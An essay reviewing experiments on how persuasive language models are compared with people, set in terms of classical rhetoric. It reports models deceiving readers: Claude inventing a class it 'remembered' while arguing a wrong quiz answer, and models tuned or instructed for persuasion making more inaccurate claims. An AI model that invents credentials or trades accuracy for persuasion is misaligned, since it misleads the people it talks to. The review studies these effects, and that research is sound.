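Sorting GPT-4's replies under "character" assumes that a model can have a character, or at least seem to. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives a well-known argument against treating models as speakers, which is that a model strings words together according to how they occurred in its training text, without any intention to communicate. Aristotle's theory supports this view, because he thought that character shows in what a person chooses and that purpose distinguishes a sophist from an honest reasoner. If a model has no purposes, it can't be honest or dishonest, and its warm replies express no goodwill.

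In Aristotle's account, ethos comes from the speech itself, from which the audience judges the speaker's character. The American rhetorician Carolyn Miller argued in 2007 that agency in rhetoric is something an audience attributes to a performer. *Towards an Ethos of Machines* (2025) likewise treats models as rhetorical agents and stresses people's role in interpreting what they write. It adds the term "zero persona" for the makers and other interested parties behind an AI tool.

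Readers attribute character to model-written text. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, people read arguments for policies without learning whether a person or a model had written them. The policies included a carbon tax and automatic voter registration, according to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* The more persuasive a model's message was, the more readers tended to see its author as factual, logical and dispassionate. More persuasive human messages were instead associated with seeing the author as unique and original. The study used early models, and the direction of cause is uncertain because people who already agree with a message may think better of its author.

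Those readers may also have imagined a human author. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment knew they were discussing their own conflicts with an AI, and still trusted it more when it took their side. A model can therefore have ethos, for the purpose of explaining persuasion, even if it has no character.

A model may write warmly only because raters liked warm answers, so its warmth is poor evidence that its advice is good for you. A friend who takes your side may also be wrong, but he has usually shown his goodwill in other ways.

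Someone who sends the council a letter drafted by a model is in a similar position to a litigant in ancient Athens who bought a speech. Litigants spoke for themselves in court, and ancient critics admired the speechwriter Lysias for writing words that suited each client's character. Lysias partly invented the character in the speech, but the client stood in front of the jurors and had to answer for it. In a conversation with a chatbot, nobody is in the client's position, because the developer who chose the training and the deployer who wrote the system prompt don't take part.

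## Do language models persuade better than people?

Early experiments mostly found that AI persuaded people about as well as humans did. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 experiments on virtual assistants, robot journalists, AI doctors and other artificial communicators. It found the same result overall, though AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do. The analysis came out in August 2023, too early to include much work on large language models.

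Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found seven studies that compared language models directly with people, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But the results varied between studies, and the studies didn't all compare the same things. Some tested short messages by GPT-3. Almost half of the participants came from one study, which compared a chatbot with campaign advertisements.

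Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by differences in model, subject and format. They estimated that models did better in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49 standard deviations. However, they fitted five explanatory factors to only 12 results, and they also estimated that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is a good reason not to rely on the analysis.

Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) later had a team of AI agents repeat the analysis from scratch in *AutoSynthesis*. The agents found eight studies, which gave models a small average lead of 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two results as broadly similar, although the intervals barely overlap. One of the eight studies should have been excluded because it measured which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them.

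### A debate and a quiz

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, education, politics and other basic details.

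When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when two people debated without them. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). When GPT-4 didn't have the details, the odds were 21.9% higher, but the confidence interval ran from −16.2% to +77.3%, so GPT-4 may have had no advantage.

The original article also concluded that personal details had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected interval for GPT-4 with personal details compared with GPT-4 without them includes zero.

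The debate format made persuasion difficult for any opponent, because participants were arguing for the other side. In most conditions, participants ended up slightly closer to the position they had been told to defend. GPT-4's instructions also limited it to one or two sentences at each stage.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025, revised 2026), Liu, Salvi and colleagues had participants take a ten-question quiz while chatting with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Each question had two possible answers, and the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong one. To give people more reason to try, the researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

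Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82% with Claude and 78% with a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with a human.

In one chat, Claude claimed that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour*, not the *Beagle*, and added, "i remember studying this in my history of science class". Claude never took such a class, but mentioning it makes the writer seem knowledgeable, which is an appeal to character in Aristotle's sense.

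Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave roughly four points by the tenth. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

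Liu and colleagues then tested another model, DeepSeek v3, against the human persuaders from the first experiment rather than recruiting new ones. The model was not clearly more persuasive overall, but it was better at getting quiz takers to choose wrong answers.

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70. A model that beats them might still lose to someone who persuades for a living.

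### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger opponents for the experiments on UK policy. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Three of the experiments measured attitudes, and the fourth measured donations. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

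The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and compete for £1,000 cash bonuses. The canvassers, who normally raise money for charities, also earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | No selection | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Won through a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
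| 56 elite debaters | Had competed at world championships; held about five practice conversations | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; had the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

These figures pool the attitude experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind.

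Selection and experience made people only slightly more persuasive. The tournament winners were 2.6 points better than people picked at random, and the canvassers were no better than the tournament winners. Persuaders within each group also differed little from one another, and no individual in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI.

The experts' choice of approach doesn't seem to explain why they lost to the AI. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI was 6.0 points ahead of them.

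For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters got a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

### Does AI only type faster?

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI that had to write at human length and speed.

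Delaying the messages was easy, but the models didn't reliably keep to a word limit. Some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on how long its messages had been so far:

*new target = (goal − share of sample collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)*

The goal was an average of 51 words per message. If a model had averaged 61 words halfway through the experiment, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words, because averaging 41 words in the second half would bring the overall average back to 51.

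In practice, the slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds, close to the debaters' pace. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, and as persuasive as the coached debaters.

The restriction also cut the AI's claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it made in a conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for claim density, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

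Persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim adds less as the total grows. If the whole 4.2-point drop came from making fewer claims, each doubling would add about 2.6 points, whether from 12 claims to 24 or from 24 to 48.

People's ratings of the AI also fit this explanation. When it had to write briefly and slowly, people rated it about 12 points lower both for making strong arguments and for teaching them something. Their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell by about half as much, and they found it more human.

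But the experiment didn't vary the number of claims on its own. Shorter messages also leave less room to explain a claim or answer an objection, and a long wait may make people lose interest. Even if the number of claims is what matters, the reason is unclear. Each claim might add something, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing. Readers might also take the length of the list as a sign that the position is well supported, as students did with nine weak arguments for a proposed exam that wouldn't affect them.

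Liu and colleagues instead attributed part of Claude's lead in the quiz to its greater use of words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the conversations about UK policy, the AI used fewer such words than people did and was still more persuasive, so certainty can't be the general explanation.

The chat software made the difference in speed larger than it would be in some real campaigns, because people couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues had good reason to block pasting, since it stopped people from pasting in AI-written answers. But a campaign worker who texts from a script wouldn't have that restriction.

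The AI's advantage is real even though it comes from speed, because a person deciding how to vote doesn't adjust for how quickly the other side can type. The slowed AI also matched coached world-championship debaters, so it had considerable skill even without its speed. But the test does show that, at least for these models, the AI's word choice doesn't make 50 of its words much more persuasive than 50 of an expert's.

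### Errors that readers missed

Hearing more claims would leave people better informed if the claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the claims from conversations and check them by searching the web. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Participants mostly couldn't tell when claims were inaccurate. After each conversation they rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and these ratings barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as closely associated with persuasion. The automated checker presumably made mistakes, which would weaken any measured relationship, but probably not enough to hide a strong one.

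The quiz takers did better because catching Claude in an error made them more sceptical. But they caught it on questions they already felt sure about, such as who painted *The Scream*. Few people know enough about ten different UK policies to do the same, just as Gorgias's voters, who know no medicine, could not catch an orator's mistakes about it.

### A pound for Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues chose a task for the donation experiment that should have suited the human experts. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or a control chatbot, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

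Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. The researchers describe Claude as more than three times as effective, which is right for these averages. But the ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

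Claude had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, a strategy that had worked in an earlier experiment. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them, though only two were about this strategy and some were about emotion. People who have just been persuaded may rate everything about the persuader more highly, so we can't tell from the ratings which tactic worked.

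This experiment didn't include a slowed version of Claude, so we don't know whether its lead depended on speed here too. The stakes were also very low. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost about £23 and raised less than seven pence. Giving away part of an unexpected bonus is much easier than setting up a monthly payment from one's own bank account. A monthly payment may require trust that a stranger in a chat window can't build in ten minutes.

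### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back. In the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Straight after | At follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

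After most of a year, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and its lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. Any effect lasting that long after one short conversation is surprising. It also counts against the idea that participants had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they would be unlikely to keep that up for months.

The AI's effect did not fade faster than that of the human persuaders, although the human effect at follow-up was too small to compare the rates precisely. Petty and Cacioppo's theory implies that the AI's effect would have faded faster if long messages arriving instantly had left readers little time to think.

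The donation effect didn't last. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

### What the contest left out

Canvassers and debaters normally use their voices and gestures, which they can't do in a typed conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may be more persuasive in person, though they cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. None of these experiments compared an AI with a canvasser on a doorstep.

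The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they were talking to. AI's lead over strangers may not extend to a doctor messaging a patient or a friend messaging a friend, who start with trust built over years. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians didn't take part either, and they might persuade better than debaters.

Participants had signed up for paid studies, so the sample didn't include people who would never do that. Within that sample, the AI's lead held in people's first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so it doesn't depend on one unusual kind of participant. The eight-week field experiment on basic income found a far smaller effect when a chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up.

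### Which model is most persuasive?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared seven models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about the US minimum wage or whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. The human comparison was a 30- to 60-second campaign-style video.

On immigration, the chatbots raised support for their side by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The comparison is useful to a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it is a weak test of persuasive skill because a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words and could answer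 objections.

The second experiment, in November 2025, tested four models. Each argued against the participant's existing view and was told either simply to persuade or to do so by giving information. The table shows the effect on support for the chatbot's side, in percentage points.

| Model | Simple instructions | Information instructions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
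| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The researchers conclude that Claude is the most persuasive model and Grok consistently the least. The combined figures support this, but the order changes with the instructions. GPT-5 came first with the simple instructions and last with the information instructions. The margins of error are also wide, partly because the effects differed between issues. On the minimum wage alone, where the estimates are more precise, Claude (16.7 points) was clearly ahead of Grok (10.7) but not of GPT-5 (14.5).

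Developers have since replaced all four models, so the ranking is out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues tested some newer ones and also found that a Claude model, Opus 4.6, did best. But they gave every model information instructions in the attitude experiments. If the newer GPT models respond to these instructions as GPT-5 did, they may be more persuasive than those results suggest, and the human experts may have competed against some models that were less persuasive than they could have been.

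## Which features of a model's text change minds, and which change behaviour?

GPT-5 dropped from first place to last when its instructions changed, which suggests that instructions can matter more than which company made the model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to separate such influences. Their three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. The researchers randomly varied which model a participant talked to, how they had trained it, its instructions, and whether it had any information about the participant. GPT-4o then picked out 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated their accuracy.

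### Size, training and instructions

The table shows how many points each change added to a model's effect on attitudes, on a 0–100 scale.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 6.9 |
| Reward model choosing among drafts (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Instructions to use information | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
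| Reward model choosing among drafts (commercial models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The gain from model size is clearest among open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, where a tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points. Commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way, showed no reliable gain from size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 3.5 points higher than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. That difference is slightly larger than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

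The researchers tried two ways of training a model to persuade. The first was imitation, in which open models learned from about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations in the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Some people in those conversations may have changed their minds because they were already wavering, and copying the model's side of the exchange wouldn't reproduce that.

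The second method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the language model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model selected which one to send. Commercial models gained much less from this than open ones, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

Hackenburg and colleagues report gains of up to 51% from post-training and 27% from instructions, but both figures are relative. Instructing models to provide information raised the average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, a 27% increase but only a little over two points. The 51% appears to describe a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 with the reward model. This made it at least as persuasive as the older, far larger GPT-4o.

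Besides telling models simply to persuade or to use information, the researchers tested six other sets of instructions. Each told the model to use one of these strategies: tell stories, point out that other people agreed, connect the position with the person's moral values ("moral reframing"), ask about the person's views and listen before arguing ("deep canvassing"), debate in a style drawn from transcripts of the UK Parliament, or choose among all these strategies.

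Giving information was the most persuasive strategy. The next-best strategy beat the simple instructions by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these two may still work well when people use them. Deep canvassing comes from doorstep conversations, and being listened to by an AI may not mean much to someone who doubts that it can care.

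### More claims, less accuracy

With the information instructions, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight strategies, claim density and persuasion had a correlation of 0.77, but its strength is very uncertain because the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of attitude change. In a separate analysis, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the conditions and 75% among commercial models.

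The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so a model instructed to give information may also have argued more directly. Length alone is a less likely explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion in the contest with expert humans was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words.

Newer models may make more claims without being prompted to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 1,500 conversations in which a newer model used the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same positions as an earlier study. The model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study, though the two studies weren't a controlled comparison of models.

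The fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 study as more accurate than inaccurate. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). But the instructions that made the best models most persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Model | Accurate claims, information instructions | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
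| GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 72% | 82% |

The reward model had a similar effect, lowering the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in open models. Training by imitation raised that share by 4.9 points but didn't make the models more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one and 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

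The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Once a model has used the best-known facts about a policy, it has to turn to more obscure ones, which it is more likely to get wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims made models more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. However, the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether fabrication persuades people.

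The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, training, instructions and personalisation. The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive by their statistical model moved attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The AI made 22.5 claims in a typical one of these conversations, and 30% of them were inaccurate. This is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation in the study.

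### Taking the facts out

Removing facts is a more direct test of whether they matter. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) did this with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with GPT-4. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

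| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. It contained far more stories and more appeals to empathy, but these evidently didn't make up for the lack of evidence and reasoning. The instructions ruled out both at once, so the experiment can't show which one people had responded to. It was also too small to detect differences of much less than six points between the other versions.

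The results for shorter replies are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more claims persuade more. These replies made 17.7 claims on average, compared with 26.2 in the standard version. At 0.30 points per claim, they should have reduced belief by about 2.5 points less than the standard version did. If extra claims matter less as their number grows, as the contest with experts suggested, the shortfall should have been about 1.5 points. Instead, the shorter replies reduced belief by an estimated 2.7 points more, with an interval from −1.5 to 6.9. A small loss of persuasive effect is still just possible, but it seems more likely that the model dropped its least relevant claims and that dropping them made little difference.

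A second experiment used GPT-5.2 and compared a conversation with a single message written for each participant. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on back-and-forth, though the message did answer reasons the participant had already written down.

### Signing a petition

All these results concern what people believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in two experiments that tested whether AI models could get people to sign real petitions on issues such as voting reform, facial recognition and pig welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and pressed the button.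 Control groups talked to an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second used different strategies, some newer models and some different petitions, so the larger increase doesn't show that models had become better at getting people to sign.

People in the first experiment also gave about 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. They clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that raised money for it, but this effect depended heavily on one petition about child poverty.

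The second experiment compared eight strategies.

| Strategy | What the AI did | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Chose among all the others | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helped the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Sought agreement in steps, from shared values to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Used vivid images to arouse empathy and outrage | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
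| Identity labelling | Described the person as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Had the person imagine having failed to act | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Explained what one person's action achieves | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Gave facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

Presenting facts about the issue was one of the most effective strategies for changing attitudes to a petition, but the least effective for getting people to sign it. Facts still raised signing by 16.2 points, so this result is no reason to leave them out. The strategies differed much less in their effects on signing than on attitudes, which some strategies did not clearly change.

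The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues rightly conclude that there is no evidence of a link, but a real link would be easy to miss with so few conditions. The approximate 95% interval for the eight strategies runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The correlations also compare conditions, not people, so they don't show that the people who signed were the ones whose opinions had stayed the same.

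Participants' reports of what they learned provide better evidence. The strategies they said they learned more from had larger effects on attitudes (r = 0.85) but not on signing (r = −0.16), and the first experiment had almost identical results.

### Opponents and supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation. Persuasion here means changing the minds of people who disagree or are unsure, and mobilisation means getting people who already agree to act. In an exploratory analysis, the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among those who had.

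Suppose the parents on Hill Street start a petition for their crossing. A driver who rates the idea 2 out of 7 might move to 4 after reading the accident figures, which is a large change of attitude, but he still has no reason to sign. A mother who rated it 7 from the start can't go any higher, yet she may sign as soon as someone asks her to sign now. The researchers checked whether their result arose only because supporters had no room left on the scale, and concluded that it didn't.

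If this explanation is right, a campaign with too few supporters needs to give people reasons to support it, while one whose supporters do nothing needs to ask them for something specific. The evidence for specific requests covers only easy actions, such as signing a petition at the end of a paid survey, which takes much less effort than going to a meeting.

### Does it help to know the reader?

Many people have worried that AI could tailor its arguments to millions of readers at once. As Salvi and colleagues point out, personalisation can only work if people respond differently to the same message. Suppose half of a town cares more about safety and half cares more about cost. If an argument that matches a person's main concern moves them by 10 points and one that doesn't moves them by 8, sending everyone the same argument moves people by 9 points on average, and perfect targeting adds a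 single point. If the mismatched argument has no effect, perfect targeting doubles the average from 5 points to 10.

Early studies suggested that text is more persuasive when it is tailored to the reader. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported four studies with 1,788 people in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to readers' psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the text matched their openness to new experiences. Much of this early evidence rests on such ratings, and a reader can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their mind. Matz and colleagues, however, also measured how much people were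 willing to pay or donate.

Studies that measured political attitudes found little or no benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 wrote using readers' personal details did no better than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage either. Critics warned against reading too much into the first result. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected later experiments to find some benefit.

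The 2025 study did find a personalisation effect, of 0.43 points. Hackenburg and colleagues tried putting people's opinions and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on personal data, and giving that data to the reward model. None of these methods added more than a point, and the researchers conclude that people mostly respond alike to the same arguments. The conversational setting may also have hidden some of the value of personal information, because people can tell a model what worries them. A model that already has this information gains little over one that learns it in the first exchange.

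Studies also define personalization differently. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separates showing people that a message is meant for them, giving them feedback about themselves, and choosing content that addresses what is stopping them from changing. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) separates fitting a model's style to someone's personality from fitting its arguments to their background and values. The replies to conspiracy believers were personal because they addressed each believer's own evidence, which is different from adjusting a message to someone's age or political party.

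Personalisation may even make people less willing to take a model's advice at first. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model on five consecutive days. One group's model had a memory of earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information. The study measured how willing people were to take the model's advice, not whether it persuaded them towards a fixed position. After the first day, willingness was 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations lower in the two personalised groups than in the third. It rose in all three groups over the week, and the questionnaire group partly caught up.

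Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model may feel intrusive if it seems to know people too soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model with a memory had nothing stored on the first day, though its instructions on how to personalise may still have changed its replies. Personalisation had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the model or on how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted. People felt closer to the model with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised.

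### Emotion, moral language and stories

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined everyday conversations with five models and found that the models used persuasive techniques in nearly every conversation. They relied mostly on logic and numbers rather than emotion, though emotional techniques were more common in conversations about mental health.

Emotional language often affects people's opinion of the speaker more than their behaviour. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), recent experiments on charitable giving varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality. These changes affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. In the petition study, by contrast, arousing empathy and outrage made people considerably more likely to sign, though so did every other strategy.

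In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), written replies that combined argument, character and emotion persuaded people who held a different view 57% of the time, compared with 42% for replies that used emotion alone. These appeals were not randomly assigned, and writers who use all three probably also write longer and more careful replies, so the combination may explain only part of the difference.

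Storytelling did worse than information in the 2025 study, but models were at a disadvantage because the instructions asked for personal experiences, which they don't have. The bus driver's letter works because he really drove the route, while a model can only invent such a story or borrow someone else's.

The word "narrative" can also mislead, because in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) it means an explanation in prose, not a story. In the study, 320 people predicted such things as whether a student would pass a course, with a prediction from GPT-4o to help them. Adding a written explanation made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their accuracy. The result shows that fluent reasons increase reliance on the AI, but it provides little evidence about storytelling.

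### Persuading without working out the other person's mind

A skilled human persuader might ask questions, work out what the listener knows and wants, and choose what to say accordingly. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game designed to test whether OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, could do the same. "Theory of mind" is the ability to understand people's behaviour through what they believe and want.

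The persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all their effects, while the target knows only some. If the target learns nothing, it keeps its first choice, and if it learns everything, it switches to another proposal the persuader doesn't want, so the persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others. In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in the other, the persuader has to ask.

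| Target | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, visible | Humans, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing an assigned role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden version, where the persuader had to find out what the target knew and wanted, o3 did no better than chance against the bot. Against people, it did at least as well as the human persuaders, though its leads in the hidden version were small enough to be due to chance. When the targets were role-playing in the hidden version, o3 asked about their knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game and disclosed 4.4 facts, while human persuaders asked 1.6 times and disclosed 1.9.

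The bot was an unusually difficult partner because it never volunteered information and kept its first choice when it rated two proposals equally. People say what they care about without being asked, and may do the persuader a favour if they lose nothing by it. So o3's failure with the bot could reflect poor planning, a bad fit with an unhelpful partner, or a weak grasp of other minds.

The 94% success rate is the best evidence here that knowing someone's values can help a model persuade them. But it comes from only 18 games, and the improvement over the hidden version was no longer clear when the researchers excluded fewer games. The values were also exactly what the target needed to make the choice, which is rarely true of a voter's age or education.

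### Where the classical terms don't fit

Claim density counts facts but ignores how they support the conclusion, so the success of information doesn't necessarily show that argument persuades. Ten loosely relevant statistics count as ten claims, while Aristotle's argument that Dorieus won a crown, because he won at Olympia, counts as one. A published statistic also resembles the witnesses and contracts that Aristotle left outside the art of rhetoric. The persuader contributes by finding it, which Roman teachers called invention, and models can do this very quickly.

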